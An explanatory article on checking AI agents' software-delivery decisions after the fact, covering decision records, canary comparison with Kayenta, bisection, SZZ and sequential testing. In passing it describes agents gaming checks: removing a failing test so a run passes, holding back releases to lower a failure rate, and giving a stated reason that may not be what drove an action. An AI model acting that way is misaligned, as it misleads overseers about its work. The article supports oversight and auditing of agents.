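# Checking AI agents' decisions after the fact in automated software delivery

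## What AI agents decide in software delivery, and what counts as a correct decision

Software delivery is the work of getting a code change from its author to the program's users. Software teams automated much of this work long ago with scripts that follow fixed rules. More recently, some teams have handed parts of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions with software tools. An agent may write the change, read the test results, release the new version or repair the running system when it fails. Each of these tasks involves decisions, and an organisation that lets an agent make hundreds of them needs a way to find out which were wrong. After-the-fact validation checks a decision by its outcome, meaning what happened in the running system or the codebase because of it, whereas testing comes before the decision takes effect.

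### One change on its way to production

Suppose an online shop's checkout page is slow because it requests a parcel carrier's prices every time a customer opens it. Storing the prices for a day would make the page faster. An agent picks up a complaint about the delay, writes the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged, or added to the shared codebase. The first kind of decision an agent can make is what change to write and whether to merge it. If the agent doesn't have permission to merge, it shares that decision with a reviewer.

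The pull request starts the delivery pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release each software change. The pipeline is often called CI/CD, short for continuous integration, which builds and tests the change, and continuous delivery, which takes it to production, the system customers use. JetBrains' *AI in DevOps* (2026), a post by a company that sells a pipeline product, treats the pipeline more as a source of evidence than as a way to save labour. A build confirms that the code compiles, tests check its behaviour, and the deployment steps make sure the change can be released and rolled back cleanly.

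The second kind of decision is how to interpret a failed test. When a test of the checkout page fails in the shop's pipeline, the new code may be at fault, or the test may be flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code, perhaps because a network connection was slow. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI systems for programming, describes agents that identify flaky tests from the logs and re-run or skip them. An agent that wrongly calls a test flaky lets a defect through, while one that wrongly blames the code looks for a fault that does not exist.

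Once the tests pass, the shop gives the new version to 5% of its visitors. A version released to a small share of traffic for comparison with the old one is called a canary. The team compares the two using telemetry (the metrics, logs and traces that a running system emits). The stored prices may also be behind a feature flag, a switch that turns functionality on or off without a new release. The third decision is whether to promote the canary to all visitors or keep it at 5%.

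If the telemetry worsens, the agent makes a fourth decision, whether to roll back to an earlier version or state. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes a design for this and illustrates it with made-up values. In its example, the agent proposes a rollback with a confidence score of 0.91, citing response times above 200 milliseconds and an error rate up by 3.2%. A separate rule engine allows the rollback if the confidence exceeds 0.8 and the version is still a canary. Otherwise it requires approval or blocks the rollback. The design relies heavily on the confidence score, but the 0.8 threshold protects the team only if rollbacks that score above it are right more often than those below, and the team can learn that only from what happened after earlier rollbacks.

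The fifth decision is how to repair a fault. Rollback is one option, but it doesn't help when a disk is full or the carrier's own servers are down. The agent might then restart a service, change a setting or write a patch, which goes through the delivery process as a new pull request. Research systems did a narrower version of this before current agents. *From Assistance to Agency*, an overview of agents in pipelines (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), describes one called Repairnator, which watched for failed builds, wrote candidate patches and submitted them as pull requests for people to review.

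### Passing tests, deciding well and ending well

People who say an agent "got it right" may mean that its output passed the tests, that its decision was reasonable given what it knew or could easily have found out, or that the outcome was good. A decision often meets one of these standards but not another.

The easiest way to check agents' decisions in bulk is to see whether their output passes its tests. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) covers 61,837 pipeline runs triggered by 3,067 agent pull requests, and it defines reliability as the proportion of runs that complete successfully. This is a sensible measure, but a run can also succeed because nobody wrote a test for the behaviour that broke, or because the agent removed the failing test, so an agent can pass every internal test and still fail customers. Some decisions, such as holding a release,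 produce no new code to test.

Whether a decision was reasonable depends on the information available at the time, the alternatives and the harm a mistake could do, so a reasonable decision can still end badly. Suppose the shop's agent runs the canary for a full day, and errors, response times and completed orders all match the old version. The carrier's contract fixes its prices until the first of the month and requires notice of any change, so storing them for a day looks safe. The agent reasonably promotes the release. Three days later the carrier breaks the contract and raises its prices without warning, and the shop undercharges for delivery until the stored prices expire.

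Suppose the agent skips the failed test from earlier without opening the log. The test happened to be flaky and the code was sound, so customers get a faster page. The decision was careless even though the outcome was good. An agent that skips failing tests without reading their logs will sooner or later skip one that failed because of a real defect, and this release's telemetry would not show the shop that risk.

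Outcomes matter because customers experience them. Over many similar decisions, they also help show how well an agent decides, since luck tends to even out and an agent that decides well should get better results than one that decides badly. In a single case, luck can outweigh the quality of the decision. Outcomes are also a poor guide to decisions that risk rare and expensive failures. A shop that loses its order database once in five years cannot wait for enough losses to calculate a rate, so it has to check whether the agent took the right precautions on the days when nothing went wrong. An organisation that judged decisions only by single outcomes would tighten the rules after a careful promotion that happened to fail, but not after a careless skip that happened to do no harm.

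The measures that pipelines already produce do little to separate these questions. Barnes and colleagues point out that build duration, deployment frequency and failure rate date from automation that followed fixed rules, and do not capture decision quality. An agent may fix a failing build but, in doing so, add to reviewers' work or start a cascade of rollbacks. Their proposed report card for agents therefore includes not only the share of failures resolved and the time that took, but also how often reviewers had to step in, how often the same failure came back, how many new faults the agent introduced, and how often it broke the limits on its actions. It also includes the override rate, which is the share of an agent's decisions that a person reverses or replaces.

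### The validation loop

The shop would check the promotion after the fact in roughly this order. First, it records what the agent decided, when, and on what evidence. It then observes the system long enough for slow effects to appear, which for delivery charges means days. When income from delivery drops, it has to trace the drop to the stored prices and rule out other causes, such as a free-delivery offer that began the same week. Next, it judges the decision, and may well conclude that the promotion was sound and the contract was the weak point. It undoes or repairs the damage by switching off the feature flag and deciding what to do about the undercharged orders. Finally, it adjusts the process, perhaps by adding delivery income to the figures that the agent must compare before the next promotion. The later steps depend on the earlier ones. Without a record of the day-long canary, for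 example, a reviewer could not tell whether the promotion was careful or reckless.

### Measures of delivery

Most organisations that measure delivery borrow their terms from DORA, a research programme at Google that studies how software teams perform. Its change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure needing immediate intervention. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, notes that this intervention is likely to be a rollback or a hotfix (a small, urgent correction). If a team makes 200 releases in a month and 10 of them need intervention, the rate is 5%.

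Recovery time, which DORA calls failed deployment recovery time, is the time it takes to recover from a failed release. It excludes outages with other causes, such as a power cut.

In 2024 DORA added a measure called the deployment rework rate, because its researchers had come to see the change failure rate as a proxy for the amount of rework a team must do. This is the share of releases that are unplanned and happen because of an incident in production. If 8 of a month's 200 releases were unplanned fixes for production incidents, the deployment rework rate is 4%.

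Revert rate is the share of changes merged into a codebase that a later change undoes. If later changes undo 30 of 1,000 merged pull requests, the rate is 3%. Revert rate is not one of DORA's five measures, and its value depends on how long after a merge one looks for reversals and whether partial reversals count. A revert and a rollback can occur separately. A team may roll production back to the previous day's version in a minute but leave the faulty code in the codebase for a week, or it may revert code that never reached a customer.

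These measures all describe a team's delivery as a whole, so they need care when applied to an agent. The change failure rate is the share of releases that fail, so it leaves out any release the agent held. An agent that holds back every doubtful version, including good ones, will lower the rate and look prudent. The rate also does not reflect volume. If agents raise the number of releases from 200 to 2,000 a month and the rate stays at 5%, the people on call face 100 failures a month instead of 10. Harvey warns against turning any of the measures into a target, which invites teams to game it, and against comparing very different applications. The same caution would apply to comparing an agent that handles only small text corrections with engineers who handle database changes.

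### How far agents have entered pipelines

The most widely available adoption figures come from JetBrains, which sells the pipeline product TeamCity. In April 2026 JetBrains reported that 73% of organisations used no AI in their pipelines. *The State of CI/CD in 2025* (2025), the JetBrains survey behind that figure, gives it as a share of respondents, several of whom could work for the same employer. The survey covered 805 people, mostly developers, DevOps engineers (who run build and release systems) and team leads. The most common reason for not using AI was unclear uses or value (60%), ahead of distrust of the results (36%) and data privacy (33%). In a separate JetBrains survey of January 2026, the share without AI in their pipelines was 78.2%, at a time when more than 90% of developers used AI somewhere in their work.

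*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that 48.8% of organisations now use AI for at least one task related to CI/CD. The figure comes from the next edition of the JetBrains survey, which opened in July (*The State of CI/CD 2026 Survey Is Now Open*, 2026). Some growth from the 27% in the 2025 survey seems likely, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the wording changed. The 2025 question covered AI in CI/CD workflows, while the 2026 figure includes work around the pipeline, such as reviewing code, writing tests and diagnosing failed builds. Only 8% reported running AI-powered steps directly within a build or test. Pogorelec gives no number of respondents.

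None of these percentages measures decisions made by agents. A developer who asks a chatbot to explain an error log and a company whose agent rolls back releases at night would both count as AI users. JetBrains distinguished four stages: no AI in the pipeline, AI that explains failures, AI that proposes fixes for people to review, and agents that trigger permitted actions themselves. It placed most teams in the first two stages.

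Barnes and colleagues reviewed the available systems and distinguish authority over a single run of the pipeline, such as writing a patch or repeating a test, from authority over the pipeline's rules, such as who must approve a release or what error rate triggers a rollback. None of the systems they examined lets an agent change the rules without human approval. They relied partly on vendors' public documentation, which they caution may be incomplete or coloured by marketing. Records from code repositories give this finding some support, since *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), summarising earlier research, describes agents' edits to pipeline configuration as uncommon.

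In practice, however, people may review agents' changes less than the product descriptions suggest. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) draws on 26,999 pull requests and examines those that change both application code and deployment files, which can alter both what a program does and how it reaches production. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' pull requests of this kind merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Those that got an explicit review waited between 15.59 and 49.80 hours. When there was no outside review, the developer who set the agent to work may still have read the change before merging it, but any check by someone else had to come after the merge. Yet Barnes and colleagues find that the safety of current systems depends mainly on outside controls such as pull request approvals and repository permissions.

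The evidence for such a second opinion is uneven across the five decisions. Public repositories preserve thousands of pull requests, test runs and merges, so researchers can study how agents write code. Promotions, holds and rollbacks mostly happen inside companies, and Barnes and colleagues note that there is not yet comparable empirical evidence on how agents govern releases.

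## Recording decisions and tracing outcomes back to them

An organisation that wants to check its agents' promotions, holds and rollbacks has to record each decision when the agent makes it, because much of the evidence soon disappears. Monitoring systems often delete detailed telemetry or reduce it to averages. The supplier may update the model, and a colleague may edit the prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. A rollback removes the canary, so nobody can measure it again. Rerunning the agent is not a reliable way to recover the original decision, because a language model can respond differently to identical inputs.

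### The decision record

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the outputs and outcomes, and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs, also calls for recording the policy that the software checked, the person it consulted and the environment in which a command ran. It treats harm as the result of a sequence of actions. For example, an agent might read yesterday's telemetry and then roll back today's canary release. Both steps may be permitted, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by seeing what each step was and the order in which they happened.

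For release decisions, a team also needs the agent's stated confidence and the versions of the model, prompt and policy, which let it compare results before and after each update. Suppose the online shop puts ten changes into one release, number 412, and its agent rolls back the canary seven minutes after the canary starts. The record of that decision below is invented. Its layout resembles the log format in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, which is part of that paper's proposal for giving agents authority in stages.

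| Field | Sample value | Later question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Decision 2093; release 412; trace 7f3a; parent task 7f1c | Which release, incident and earlier steps belong to this decision? |
| Inputs seen | Checkout errors from 14:00 to 14:06: canary 1.9%, old version 0.4%; list of ten changes | What did the agent know, and what did it fail to look up? |
| Model and prompt | Model build 5.2; prompt version 18 | Did wrong rollbacks become more common after an update? |
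| Policy | Release rules version 7: no approval needed for a canary rollback above 0.8 confidence | Did the rules of that day allow the action? |
| Options considered | Roll back; hold at 5%; switch off a feature flag | Did the agent weigh a less disruptive alternative? |
| Action | 14:07: restored release 411 for all visitors; command succeeded | What changed, and did the change take effect? |
| Stated confidence | 0.86 | Are decisions with this score right about that often? |
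| Human involvement | No approval; alert to the on-call engineer at 14:08 | Did a person approve the action, or only hear of it afterwards? |
| Stated reason | "Release 412 raised the checkout error rate" | What claim does a reviewer have to check? |

The identifiers make the other fields usable. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one identifier for the whole workflow, one for the current task and one for the task that called it. With these, a reviewer can trace the rollback up to the job that started the canary and down to each command. Without shared identifiers, the evidence tends to be fragmented. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how network, identity, device and data controls can each log only part of the same action, and proposes one combined record. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic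 AI for Critical Systems* (2026) likewise calls for a single recoverable chain from the user's request to the final action.

The pipeline should write the first part of the record before the agent acts. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes a logging design in which the software makes an entry before an action and another if the action fails, so even a command that crashes leaves a trace. What happens to customers over the following days belongs in a separate, dated entry. If someone edits the original inputs once the outcome is known, a later reviewer can no longer tell what information the agent had when it acted.

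### Checking the agent's stated reason

In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, the log also includes the agent's chain of reasoning, to show why the agent acted as well as what it did. This reasoning is worth keeping, but a reviewer still has to check it. A language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, by producing a plausible continuation of its input. The rationale may name the factor that determined the action, or one that only sounds like a good reason. Suppose the shop's prompt also told the agent to be extra careful in the week before a sale. The agent might have rolled back any release that week, whatever the error rate, and still have given errors as its reason.

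A reviewer can first look at the tool calls. If the agent never requested the error rate before the rollback, the stated reason is probably wrong. If it did, the reviewer can replay the decision in a test environment with the recorded model, prompt and inputs, then repeat the replay with only the canary's error rate changed, from 1.9% to 0.4%. The reviewer needs to run each version several times because the agent's answers vary. If the agent rolls back just as often with the lower rate, the original rollback probably did not depend on the error rate. A clear difference shows how the model tends to respond to these inputs, but it does not prove what happened in the original run.

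If the agent supplies the options it considered and its stated confidence, these are its own account of the decision. The pipeline can record the inputs, versions and action independently, so a reviewer can compare the agent's account with that record.

A rationale can accurately record why the agent acted and still be wrong about what happened in the shop. For example, the agent may have acted because it believed that release 412 was causing the errors, when the cause was an outage at the parcel carrier. Finding the cause of the errors takes a separate investigation.

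### From an incident to the candidate releases

That investigation usually begins with an alert and some logs. *Inquest* (2026), which describes an agent for finding faulty code, points out that logs show where the system detected a failure, which may be some distance from the cause. In the shop, the error appears in the code that displays delivery prices, but that code may only have received a bad value from elsewhere.

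The team therefore lists everything that changed shortly before the errors began, including releases of other services, new settings, feature flags and outside events such as a carrier outage. At a large company this list can be very long. *DrP* (2025), an account of Meta's investigation system, describes models that rank thousands of code and configuration changes by matching text, by timing relative to the alert and by what is known about the on-call team's situation. The ranking helps engineers decide where to look first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this triage and separates it from deciding the cause, which it leaves to people because that decision may lead someone to retrain a model or rewrite an incident report.

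In the shop, the errors stop after the rollback. This suggests that release 412 caused them, unless the carrier recovered in the same minute. An automated comparison of the canary with the old version would help separate the two explanations, since a carrier outage should affect both versions.

The release still contains ten changes. If the shop had released them one at a time and waited long enough after each, the errors would have begun with one particular change. Because it released them together, any of the ten could be the cause, and so could any of the 45 pairs, since two changes might fail only in combination. If the payments service also released six changes that afternoon, there are 16 possible single causes and 120 pairs. The checkout service can be at any of 11 points in its history (before the first change or after any of the ten) and the payments service at any of seven, so a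 team might have to test 77 combinations of versions. Two overlapping canaries make the cause even harder to find if the same visitors receive both, because their errors could come from either.

Teams accept this because batching requires fewer test runs as long as the batches pass. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) gives the extreme case of 50 changes that all need the same tests, where one successful run of the batch saves 49 others. When a batch fails, finding the change responsible takes extra runs, which offsets some of the saving. In the paper's example of eight changes, the first six test executions find a failure, and finding its cause takes six more.

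### Bisection

Bisection finds the first faulty version by testing halfway points in the change history. It needs a version that works, a later one that fails, and a test that tells them apart. The shop's team turns a failed order from the logs into a test. Release 411 passes, and release 412, which adds ten changes, fails. The team builds a version with only the first five changes, and it passes, so the fault must have appeared in changes 6 to 10. A version with the first seven fails and one with the first six passes, so the failure began with change 7. Finding the faulty change among ten takes at most four such tests.

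The number of tests grows slowly with the number of commits (saved changes in the code history) because each test rules out about half of those remaining. In *BISCEPTER* (2026), standard bisection took 18 tests to find the cause of a bug in GCC, a widely used compiler, among 172,573 commits. A version that used past data on how recently bugs tend to have entered the code took 10. But a single step can take several hours for SAP's database HANA, according to *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025). The failing batches in that study averaged 18.48 commits, and weighting the search towards suspicious code reduced the number of steps in 18 of 23 cases and increased it in three.

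Flaky tests are the best-documented source of error. If the version with five changes had failed by chance, the shop's team would have searched only changes 1 to 5. The versions with three and four changes would have passed, so the team would have blamed change 5, which was harmless.

*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Google uses to reduce this risk. It assigns a probability to each change being the culprit and to there being no culprit, then updates them all with Bayes' rule after each test. In the shop's case there are eleven possibilities, each starting at 1/11. Suppose the test fails by chance 10% of the time, and it fails on the version with the first five changes. That failure was certain if one of those five is the culprit, and had a 10% chance under each of the six other possibilities. The probability that the culprit is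 among changes 1 to 5 is now 5 / (5 + 6 × 0.1), or about 89%. Changes 6 to 10 together keep about 9%, and the remaining 2% is for no culprit. Ordinary bisection would have ruled out changes 6 to 10, but this method can return to them. A pass would rule out the first five, because the method assumes that broken code never passes.

Henderson and colleagues compared simple bisection with the new method on 13,600 test breakages at Google. About 40% of the breakages had no culprit, only a flaky test. When there was a culprit, simple bisection found it in about 96.1% of cases and the new method in 97.5%. The new method's advantage was much larger when there was no culprit. The reference answers came from Google's production version of the new method, so the comparison may favour it somewhat, although the team checked those answers with repeated reruns. The breakages were also all failures of existing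 tests, whereas after a production incident someone first has to reproduce the failure, which may depend on customers' data or heavy traffic.

Bisection also identifies only the change at which a failure first appears. Suppose change 3 let staff list products without a weight, and change 7 began using the weight to calculate delivery prices. Checkout then fails for any product without a weight. Bisection correctly identifies change 7, but not change 3, which was also necessary for the failure.

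### The SZZ algorithm

When no test can reproduce a failure, a team may still be able to trace its source by starting from the repair. The SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, starts with the commit that fixed a bug. It finds the earlier commits that last touched the lines the fix deleted or altered, and reports those commits as the source of the bug. Researchers use it to label thousands of past changes as faulty or sound because it needs only the code history and a list of fixes.

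The last commit to touch a line may only have reformatted it, and a fix may include unrelated edits. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, tested the SZZ algorithm on 79 bugs in Java programs whose developers had named the commit at fault. The basic version reported 186 commits, of which 52 were right and 134 were wrong, and it missed the source of 27 bugs. Better filters do not help when the fault and the fix are in different places. If a developer renames a function and forgets to update the code that calls it, the fix changes the caller, whose history does not contain the renaming. Kondo and colleagues cite research on the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of the commits that introduced bugs had no file in common with the fix.

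When a fix only adds code, SZZ has no earlier line to trace. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations on artificial code histories. In the 14 cases where the fix only added code, none of the tools identified a commit. The shop could easily produce such a case by adding a check for products without a weight. Agents that tend to forget such checks would therefore look better in an SZZ count than agents whose mistakes are in the lines they write. Tracing further back doesn't solve the problem, because it can also pick up commits that didn't cause the bug. For this reason, one tool gave fully correct answers in 156 of 279 cases when it looked one step back, but in only 28 when it looked three steps back. Artificial histories can show when a tool fails, but not how often this happens in real projects.

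Agents may do this work better than line tracing does. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent, the same 79 fixes and let it search the history freely. It mostly read through earlier commits and then inspected the promising ones. On average, about 61 of the 80 commits it named were right, and each run cost about 17 cents and took about 50 seconds. In 22 cases it disagreed with the developers' answer at least once. Inspection showed that the agent was wrong in six of these and the developers' answer was wrong in seven, while nine were ambiguous or incomplete. In four of those nine, one commit had introduced a hidden fault and a later one had triggered it, much like changes 3 and 7. After Kondo and colleagues corrected or removed the disputed cases, about 94% of the commits the agent named were right, but an organisation investigating its own incidents cannot remove the ambiguous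 cases.

Some companies rely on engineers to link incidents to the changes that caused them. At Amazon Prime Video, engineers write a report after an incident and identify the commits responsible. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, used a language model to extract those links because teams formatted their reports differently, and had experts check the links from 2024. They began with 377 reports and ended with 149 commits, partly because they limited the study to certain packages and programming languages. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) comes from an unnamed company with tens of thousands of pull requests a day, and covers only outages that engineers could attribute to a single pull request. Such data leave out failures like the shop's.

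### From the commit to the decision

A commit is usually the product of several decisions. For example, one agent writes a change, someone merges it, and another agent includes it in the canary release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes checking, for each decision, whether the failure would still have happened if a correct action had replaced the one taken and everything before it had stayed the same. It also proposes checking whether the agent had the relevant information.

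Which decision caused the shop's failure depends on timing. If change 3 was already in the codebase when the agent began change 7, the agent could have seen that weights might be missing, and its decision to write the code without a check was at fault. If two agents began from the same older code, each change may have been valid by itself, and the failure arose only when both were merged. In that case, the decision to merge the second change without testing the combination is more likely at fault. The rollback looks sound in either case, although the agent had not checked whether the carrier was working.

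To apply the test, the team has to find the record of the agent that wrote the commit. If the pipeline stored no identifier, the team may have to rely on how the commit credits the agent. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), some agents appear as the commit's author, but more often they add a co-author trailer, a line in the commit message that credits another contributor.

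*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined this trailer in 71,677 pull requests from six agents. It appeared in 1.2% of Codex's pull requests and 95.7% of Devin's.

| Agent | Pull requests | With trailer | Merged, with trailer | Merged, without trailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 35,521 | 1.2% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Copilot | 23,496 | 89.8% | 55.1% | 13.2% |
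| Devin | 6,172 | 95.7% | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Cursor | 4,059 | 84.6% | 50.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,942 | 78.4% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Google Jules | 487 | 3.3% | 62.5% | 58.0% |

Across all six agents, developers merged 55.6% of the pull requests with a trailer and 77.5% of those without, a difference of about 22 points. But Codex supplied half of the data, had a high merge rate and almost never used the trailer. Without Codex, the merge rate is almost 24 points higher for pull requests with the trailer. Neither difference measures the trailer's effect. Most of Copilot's pull requests without a trailer were drafts with a single commit, and the large gap between its pull requests with and without one disappears among those with several commits. After adjusting for the agent, task, size and repository, Yu and colleagues found no stable association in either direction. A company that used the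 trailer to compare agents' work with people's could also mistake a difference in the mix of pull requests for a difference between agents and people, and would count every unmarked agent commit as human.

Many commits written by agents may not name the agent. In a mathematics project that language models wrote entirely (*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, 2026), only 788 of 2,778 commits carried an agent's name. Horikawa, Li and colleagues note in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that users can reword Claude Code's mark or turn Cursor's off, and that one popular editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. They also tried to recognise agents' commits with the marks removed. If agents made 5.9% of commits, the rate of marked agent commits in their data, at most a third of those flagged by their best detector would be from agents.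 They recommend that makers of coding agents record authorship at the time of the commit. Even a reliable mark would identify only the tool, so a team would still need the decision record to find the model version, the prompt and the later choice to release.

The available figures on how many organisations can trace outcomes back to decisions come from vendors whose products address the gap they report. Perforce (2026), which sells software delivery tools, surveyed 820 technology professionals, more than half of them top executives. Only 39% reported full automated audit trails, although 77% had confidence in AI outputs. Monte Carlo (2026), which sells monitoring for data and AI systems, surveyed 165 people who build or run agents at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 47% said their systems were easy to trace from end to end when something went wrong. Neither figure is specific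 to release decisions.

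## Comparing the new version with the old in production

The canary and the old version run at the same time, so comparing them can separate a fault in release 412 from an outage at the parcel carrier. The team can use the old version's results to estimate the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had the agent not released the change. The comparison checks the earlier decision to merge and provides the evidence for deciding whether to promote the canary.

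### The steps of the comparison

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google built to evaluate its own canaries. In the same year, Google and Netflix released Kayenta, an open-source tool that automates the evaluation. Kayenta predates today's agents, but an agent that promotes releases needs much the same comparison between the new version and the old.

The shop first sends 5% of its visitors, chosen at random, to the canary. If it sent only its own staff, who rarely place real orders, any difference in results between the versions might come from the people rather than the code.

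The shop then starts a fresh copy of the old version, called the baseline, and gives it another 5%. The other 90% stay on the existing servers. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that a new baseline reduces startup effects. A server that has just started is often slow because it has not yet stored the data it uses most, so comparing the canary with servers that have run for weeks could make the release look slower than it is. The canary and the baseline typically have three servers each.

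Next, Kayenta collects the same metrics from both, such as errors, response times and processor use. The team must also decide how to handle missing data. According to *How canary judgment works*, from the documentation for Spinnaker, the delivery platform that runs Kayenta, a team can have the software replace missing values with zeros. That makes sense for error counts, since a healthy server may report no errors. But a canary that crashed before reporting anything would look healthy too. The shop should therefore include a metric that must always have data, such as completed orders, and count its absence as a failure.

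Kayenta uses the Mann-Whitney U test to check each metric for a difference between the versions. The test compares the order of the readings instead of their averages. Suppose the shop has five one-minute readings of checkout response time from each version. The baseline's are 180, 185, 190, 200 and 210 milliseconds, and the canary's are 195, 205, 215, 220 and 900. If each canary reading is paired with each baseline reading, the canary's is higher in 22 of the 25 pairs. If the versions did not differ, it would be higher in about half. Dealing the ten readings at random into two groups of five would give a split at least this uneven about 5.6% of the time. Kayenta requires 98% confidence by default, so it would not flag this metric.

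The test uses only the order of the readings, so the reading of 900 counts no more than one of 225 would. This prevents a single unusual minute from deciding the result, but it also makes the test poor at detecting faults that severely affect a few requests.

Kayenta also ignores small differences. It takes the median difference over all the pairs, here 20 milliseconds, and sets a tolerance band of a quarter of that on either side of zero. It flags the metric only if the whole 98% confidence interval (the range of differences that fit the data) lies outside the band. A team can also set a minimum difference. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23%, more than the 20% the team allows, but the canary passes because the readings vary too much to rule out chance.

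Finally, Kayenta combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, and the total is a weighted average of the group scores. Suppose the shop gives errors a weight of 50, response times 30 and resource use 20, and the groups score 75, 100 and 75. The total is 82.5. If the shop has set 95 as a pass and 75 as marginal, 82.5 is marginal, so the pipeline pauses for a person to decide. A pass promotes the canary and a failure rolls it back. Because an average can hide a serious fault, a team can mark a metric as critical, and a large enough change in that metric sets the whole score to zero.

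### How much traffic a canary needs

A canary may pass because the release is harmless, or because too few customers used it for a fault to show. For error rates, a standard formula gives the number of requests that each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the worse rate the team wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test detects a rise from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five.

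Suppose the shop has a normal error rate of 0.10% and wants to detect a rise to 0.15%. The bracket comes to about 0.0025 and the squared difference to 0.00000025, so their ratio is about 10,000. Multiplying by 7.84 gives about 78,000 requests in each group. A canary that receives 10 requests a second needs about 2.2 hours to serve that many.

| Rise in error rate | Requests in each group | Time at 10 requests a second |
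|---|---|---|
| 0.10% to 1.00% | 1,100 | 2 minutes |
| 0.10% to 0.20% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.10% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.10% to 0.12% | 431,000 | 12 hours |
| 0.10% to 0.11% | 1.65 million | 46 hours |

The number of requests needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the difference is squared. Release 412 was an easy case. With this traffic, the canary would have served about 3,600 requests in the six minutes before the agent acted and returned roughly 68 errors, compared with 14 at the old version's rate. For a service with one request every ten seconds, the canary would need nine days to detect the rise in error rate from 0.10% to 0.15%.

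The formula also assumes that requests are independent. But a customer whose payment fails may press the button ten times and produce ten errors, so the shop needs more traffic than the formula suggests, or should count customers instead of requests. Either way, the decision record should include how many requests the canary served, because an agent that promotes the new version after ten quiet minutes has ruled out a disaster but not a 50% increase in the error rate.

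### Many metrics and repeated looks

Testing more metrics catches more kinds of fault but also produces more false alarms. If a release is harmless and a team tests each metric at the 5% level, each metric has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. With twenty independent metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real metrics tend to move together, so the actual chance is usually lower.

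One remedy is to divide the 5% among the metrics and test each at 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. In the shop's example, this stricter test raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02, so the canary needs about 149,000 requests, which takes just over four hours. Kayenta's score is a looser remedy, since a single flagged metric lowers the total without necessarily failing the canary.

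Checking the data repeatedly as they arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm. Even when two versions are identical, the measured gap between them drifts up and down. A single check at a time fixed in advance has a 5% chance of finding the gap beyond the limit. Someone who checks every minute and stops at the first bad result has many more chances of a false alarm.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix using Kayenta repeatedly ran tests designed to be run only once, hoping to catch faults early. To measure the effect, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which both versions were identical, and tested at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100.

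Their remedy is a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. The test estimates, for each version, the share of readings below every possible value, and puts a margin of error around that curve. For a single look at n readings, with α as the accepted chance of error, the margin is

√[ln(2/α) / 2n]

For a margin that holds at every look, however many there are, Lindon and colleagues use

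0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

where e is about 2.718. With 5,000 readings and α at 5%, the first margin is 1.9 percentage points and the second is 3.9. The team can look whenever it likes, but needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

The test reports a difference as soon as the margins around the two curves no longer overlap at some value. In the simulation, it raised no false alarms. It can detect changes that leave the average alone, such as a few very long waits offset by slightly shorter ones. The team also sets the largest difference it considers harmless, and the test stops once the data rule out anything larger. An agent following this rule promotes a release based on evidence that any difference is small, rather than on a failure to find one.

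Lindon and colleagues describe two real faults at Netflix. One release delayed the start of videos, and the test detected it after about 65 seconds. Another stopped videos from playing on several devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. They estimate that the older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. These times may not be typical, because Netflix has far more traffic than most companies and the team chose which successes to present. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a sequential test for data that arrive as counts, such as errors. This test compares how often events occur in each version and allows for traffic that varies during the day.

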